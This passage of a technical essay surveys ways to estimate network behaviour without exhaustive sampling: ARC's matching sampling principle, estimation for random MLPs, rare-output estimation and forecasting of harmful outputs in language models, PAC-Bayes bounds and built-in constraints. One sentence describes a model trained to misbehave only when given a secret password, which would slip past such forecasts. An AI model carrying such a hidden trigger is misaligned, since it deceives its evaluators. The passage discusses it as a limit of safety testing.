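The saving in samples depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one input in a billion triggers all three together. An alarm then has a probability of about 10^-9, a billion times the estimate, but each condition's own rate rises by only 0.1%, which three million samples could not detect. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from understanding the network and its inputs, and the programme is mostly about getting that understanding in a form a computer can use.

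The group's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let *M* be a network with weights *θ* that takes a context *c* and a random input *x*. For every architecture there should be an estimator *G*, and for every setting of the weights an explanation *π* of roughly the same length as the weights or shorter, such that for every tolerance *ε*:

- *G* takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/*ε*² times.
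- E_*c*[(*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − E_*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ *ε*² E_*c*[Var_*x* *M*(*c*, *x*)].
- *G* is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The right side of the inequality is the squared error that 1/*ε*² random samples would give. With *ε* = 0.01, for example, *G* is allowed the time of about 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 samples. The context prevents the trivial solution of putting the answer in the explanation, because a short explanation cannot list the answers for every context.

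The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the post gives an example. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0 and contains nothing else of use. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. An ordinary tester would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator has no basis for extrapolating from those inputs to the others, so it changes its estimate only for the 100 it has checked. For inputs of 133 bits, its estimated average would be 100/2^133, or about 10^-38. The estimator thus follows premise 2 exactly, and any conclusion it reaches about other inputs has to come from the explanation.

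A second example shows what a useful explanation might contain. A circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, although a rough calculation predicts 50%. Detecting the difference would take about 10,000 random samples. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. The circuit then has low effective dimension, but this follows from the circuit itself rather than from an assumption about the world.

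Nobody has proved the principle, and even if an explanation exists, it may be hard to find. A stronger version requires a procedure that builds the explanation alongside training and takes about as long. By the end of 2025, the group had reported methods that matched sampling on several problems with random components, such as estimating the share of a sphere that satisfies many randomly chosen linear conditions. It also had partial results for a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained.

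### Results for random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) solved a larger case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimated the average output of a given fully connected network with random weights, over normally distributed inputs, without running it.

If the input *x* to the two-unit network from the verification example now follows the standard normal distribution, a textbook formula gives each unit an average of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, so the average output is 0.798. A thousand random samples would give this only to within about 0.02. In a deeper network, the values reaching the second layer are no longer exactly normal. The method therefore tracks, layer by layer, the averages, the correlations between pairs of units and, for more accuracy, higher-order statistics that measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

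Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and a large enough width *n*, their best method reaches a given accuracy about *n* times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU units. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current program is often slower than sampling in running time, according to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

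The new method's advantage over sampling grew for rare events. The team changed the last hidden layer so that each unit output 1 above a high threshold and 0 otherwise. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 2 in a million.

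None of this applies yet to trained networks. The method works because random weights make higher-order statistics small, but training can make particular ones large. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step is to keep the explanation up to date as training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder. In August 2026, *Returning to ARC* called the whole agenda "an ambitious bet". ARC has also run a public contest on networks with 32 layers. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, describes an entry that runs no samples through the network it is analysing, but includes a component trained on data.

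The method also needs a formula for the input distribution. Wu and colleagues mention board games as a suitable setting, and suggest that if the conjecture is right, one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. A uniform distribution over all legal positions can be defined formally, but the distribution of positions from club games is known only through recorded games, so the only description of it is still the kind of random sample that the researchers hope to replace.

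### Estimating rare outputs of trained models

Researchers have tried less ambitious methods on trained language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small models with one to four layers would choose a particular next token on random inputs. They picked tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and checked the estimates against about four billion samples. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost never turn up a token with a probability of 10^-7.

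One method, importance sampling, draws inputs likely to produce a rare output more often than they would normally occur, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose an output appears only when a prompt begins with a particular pair of words, and each word is drawn independently from 1,000 equally likely ones. The output's probability is then 10^-6. If a search finds the pair, the sampler can draw each of its words half the time, so that one prompt in four produces the output. Weighting each success by (0.001/0.5)², or 4 × 10^-6, gives an expected estimate of a quarter of that, which is the correct 10^-6.

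If a second pair of words also produced the output, the true probability would be 2 × 10^-6. But 10,000 prompts drawn in this way would almost certainly miss the second pair, and the estimate would be half the true value. Importance sampling is therefore accurate only if the search has found all the main ways of producing the output. The repeated attacks on KataGo show that a search can miss some.

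The other kind of method extrapolates from the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs. A model picks the token with the highest score. Suppose a rare token's score is on average 10 points below the highest score among the other tokens, and this gap has a standard deviation of 2. If the gap follows a normal distribution, the model picks the rare token with a probability of 3 × 10^-7. If it follows a logistic distribution, which has a similar bell shape but heavier tails, the probability is about 10^-4, or 400 times higher. The estimate therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the tail.

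Wu and Hilton found that both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling and that importance sampling did best. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, describes how the team then turned to simpler networks and the matching sampling principle.

A language model usually picks its words at random, so each query has some probability of producing a given harmful answer, even if that answer never appears in testing. When the answer is a fixed text, this probability can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how the largest such probability in a set of queries grows as the set gets larger.

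They assume that −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is a query's probability of producing the answer, has an exponential tail. The largest value then rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^-8 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^-5. The size of the exponent has fallen from 8 to 5, and each further tenfold increase in queries should again multiply it by about five eighths. The forecast probability for the worst query is then about 0.07% among 10,000 queries, 1% among 100,000 and 6% among a million. An ordinary test with 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answers.

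Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method gets more information from a test with no failures than the rule of three does, because it uses how close each query came to failing. It assumes that the tail keeps its shape and that later queries come from the same source. A model trained to misbehave only when it sees a secret password could violate the first assumption, because queries without the password might show no sign of the problem.

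### Bounds from compression

The bound for functions with short descriptions, which applies to a network that someone can compress to *K* bits, belongs to a larger family called PAC-Bayes bounds. They apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution *Q*, which may depend on the training data. Before seeing the data, the user has to fix another distribution *P*. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of *n* independent training examples, every *Q* satisfies

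true error ≤ training error + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/*δ*))/(2*n*))

Both errors are averages over networks drawn from *Q*, and KL(*Q*‖*P*) measures how far *Q* differs from *P*. If *Q* puts all its probability on a single function *f*, this term is ln(1/*P*(*f*)), which gives almost the same bound as before. Spreading *Q* over many networks can tighten the bound when the exact weights do not matter. Suppose *P* is uniform between −1 and 1 for a given weight, and any value in an interval of length 0.25 works equally well. If *Q* is uniform over that interval, the weight adds only ln 8, or 3 bits, to the KL term, although a computer may store it in 32 bits.

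Even 3 bits per weight is too many. To guarantee a gap of less than 20 percentage points between training error and true error with 50,000 examples, the whole network must be described in at most about 5,800 bits. Researchers therefore restrict training to a few directions in weight space and compress the result heavily.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, did this for a model of GPT-2's size. The best bound was about 12.1 bits per token, whereas guessing evenly among 50,257 tokens gives 15.6. The bound therefore proves that the compressed model learned something that carries over to new text. But it is far from tight, since good models of that size achieve fewer than five bits. In 2024, the team treated tokens rather than whole documents as data points and obtained informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights.

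An ordinary test set gives a much tighter figure, but these bounds use only the training data and help to explain why the model generalises, by showing that a short description fits a great deal of data. They require the examples to be independent draws from one distribution. Like a test, they concern only the average over that distribution, so a compressed network that recognises cows by the grass would still have an excellent bound.

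### Properties that hold by construction

Designers can sometimes make a kind of error impossible. Ruoss and colleagues' chess program evaluates only legal moves, so unlike the network that Mészáros and colleagues trained, it cannot play an illegal move in any position, whatever its network has learned. Its moves therefore don't need to be tested for legality.

Symmetries work in a similar way. Rotating and reflecting a chess board without pawns or castling rights gives eight equivalent versions. If *f* is any evaluation network, a program can instead use the average

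*F*(*x*) = (*f*(*g*₁*x*) + ... + *f*(*g*₈*x*))/8

where *g*₁ to *g*₈ produce the eight versions. Starting from a different version only changes the order of the terms, so *F* always gives equivalent positions the same evaluation. This would remove the contradictions between equivalent boards that researchers found in Leela, at the cost of eight times the computation. The common evaluation could still be wrong, though.

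Designers can also force an output to rise whenever a chosen input rises, for instance by allowing only positive weights and units whose outputs never decrease as their inputs rise. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, where a wider query should never get a smaller estimate. The competition checks this after training, but a network designed this way would not need the check.

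A false constraint does more damage than a missing one, because no amount of data can correct it. In chess, for example, an extra pawn can make a player's position worse. Two knights cannot force checkmate against a bare king, but in many positions they can if the defender also has a pawn, because the pawn gives the defender a move and so prevents stalemate, which would be a draw. A network built with the plausible constraint that an extra pawn never hurts would have to misjudge some of these endgames.

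### Whether the assumption has only moved

A critic could object that each of these methods only replaces one assumption with another. A tester assumes that future inputs will resemble the sample, someone using a verifier assumes that the verified region contains the inputs that matter, and a forecaster assumes a shape for the tail of the distribution. If people support these assumptions with more samples, they face the original problem that the input space is too large to sample.

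The objection is correct that all of these methods need an assumption, and premise 2 implies that this is unavoidable. But researchers can examine an explicit assumption separately from the network. The table gives some possible ways to discover that such an assumption is false.

| Method | What it assumes | How to look for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The region and the property match what people care about | Collect real inputs that fall outside the region |
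| Multiplying separate probabilities | The conditions are independent | Find inputs that meet one condition and count how many meet another |
| Importance sampling | The search found the main causes of the output | Search again with a different method |
| Extrapolating a tail | The tail keeps its shape | Compare a forecast with a larger sample |
| PAC-Bayes bounds | Examples are independent draws from the distribution in use | Check whether new inputs resemble the old ones |
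| Built-in properties | The constraint is true of the task | Derive it from the rules, or find an exception |

The assumption behind a network's learned features is harder to examine because nobody has written it down. Once someone states it, for example as "the type of ground predicts which animal is present", a farmer can reject it without knowing anything about neural networks.

Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others. The symmetry of chess boards follows from the rules, so checking it needs no data. The shape of a tail is very hard to check, because the only direct test of a forecast for a million queries is to run about a million queries, which the forecast was meant to avoid.
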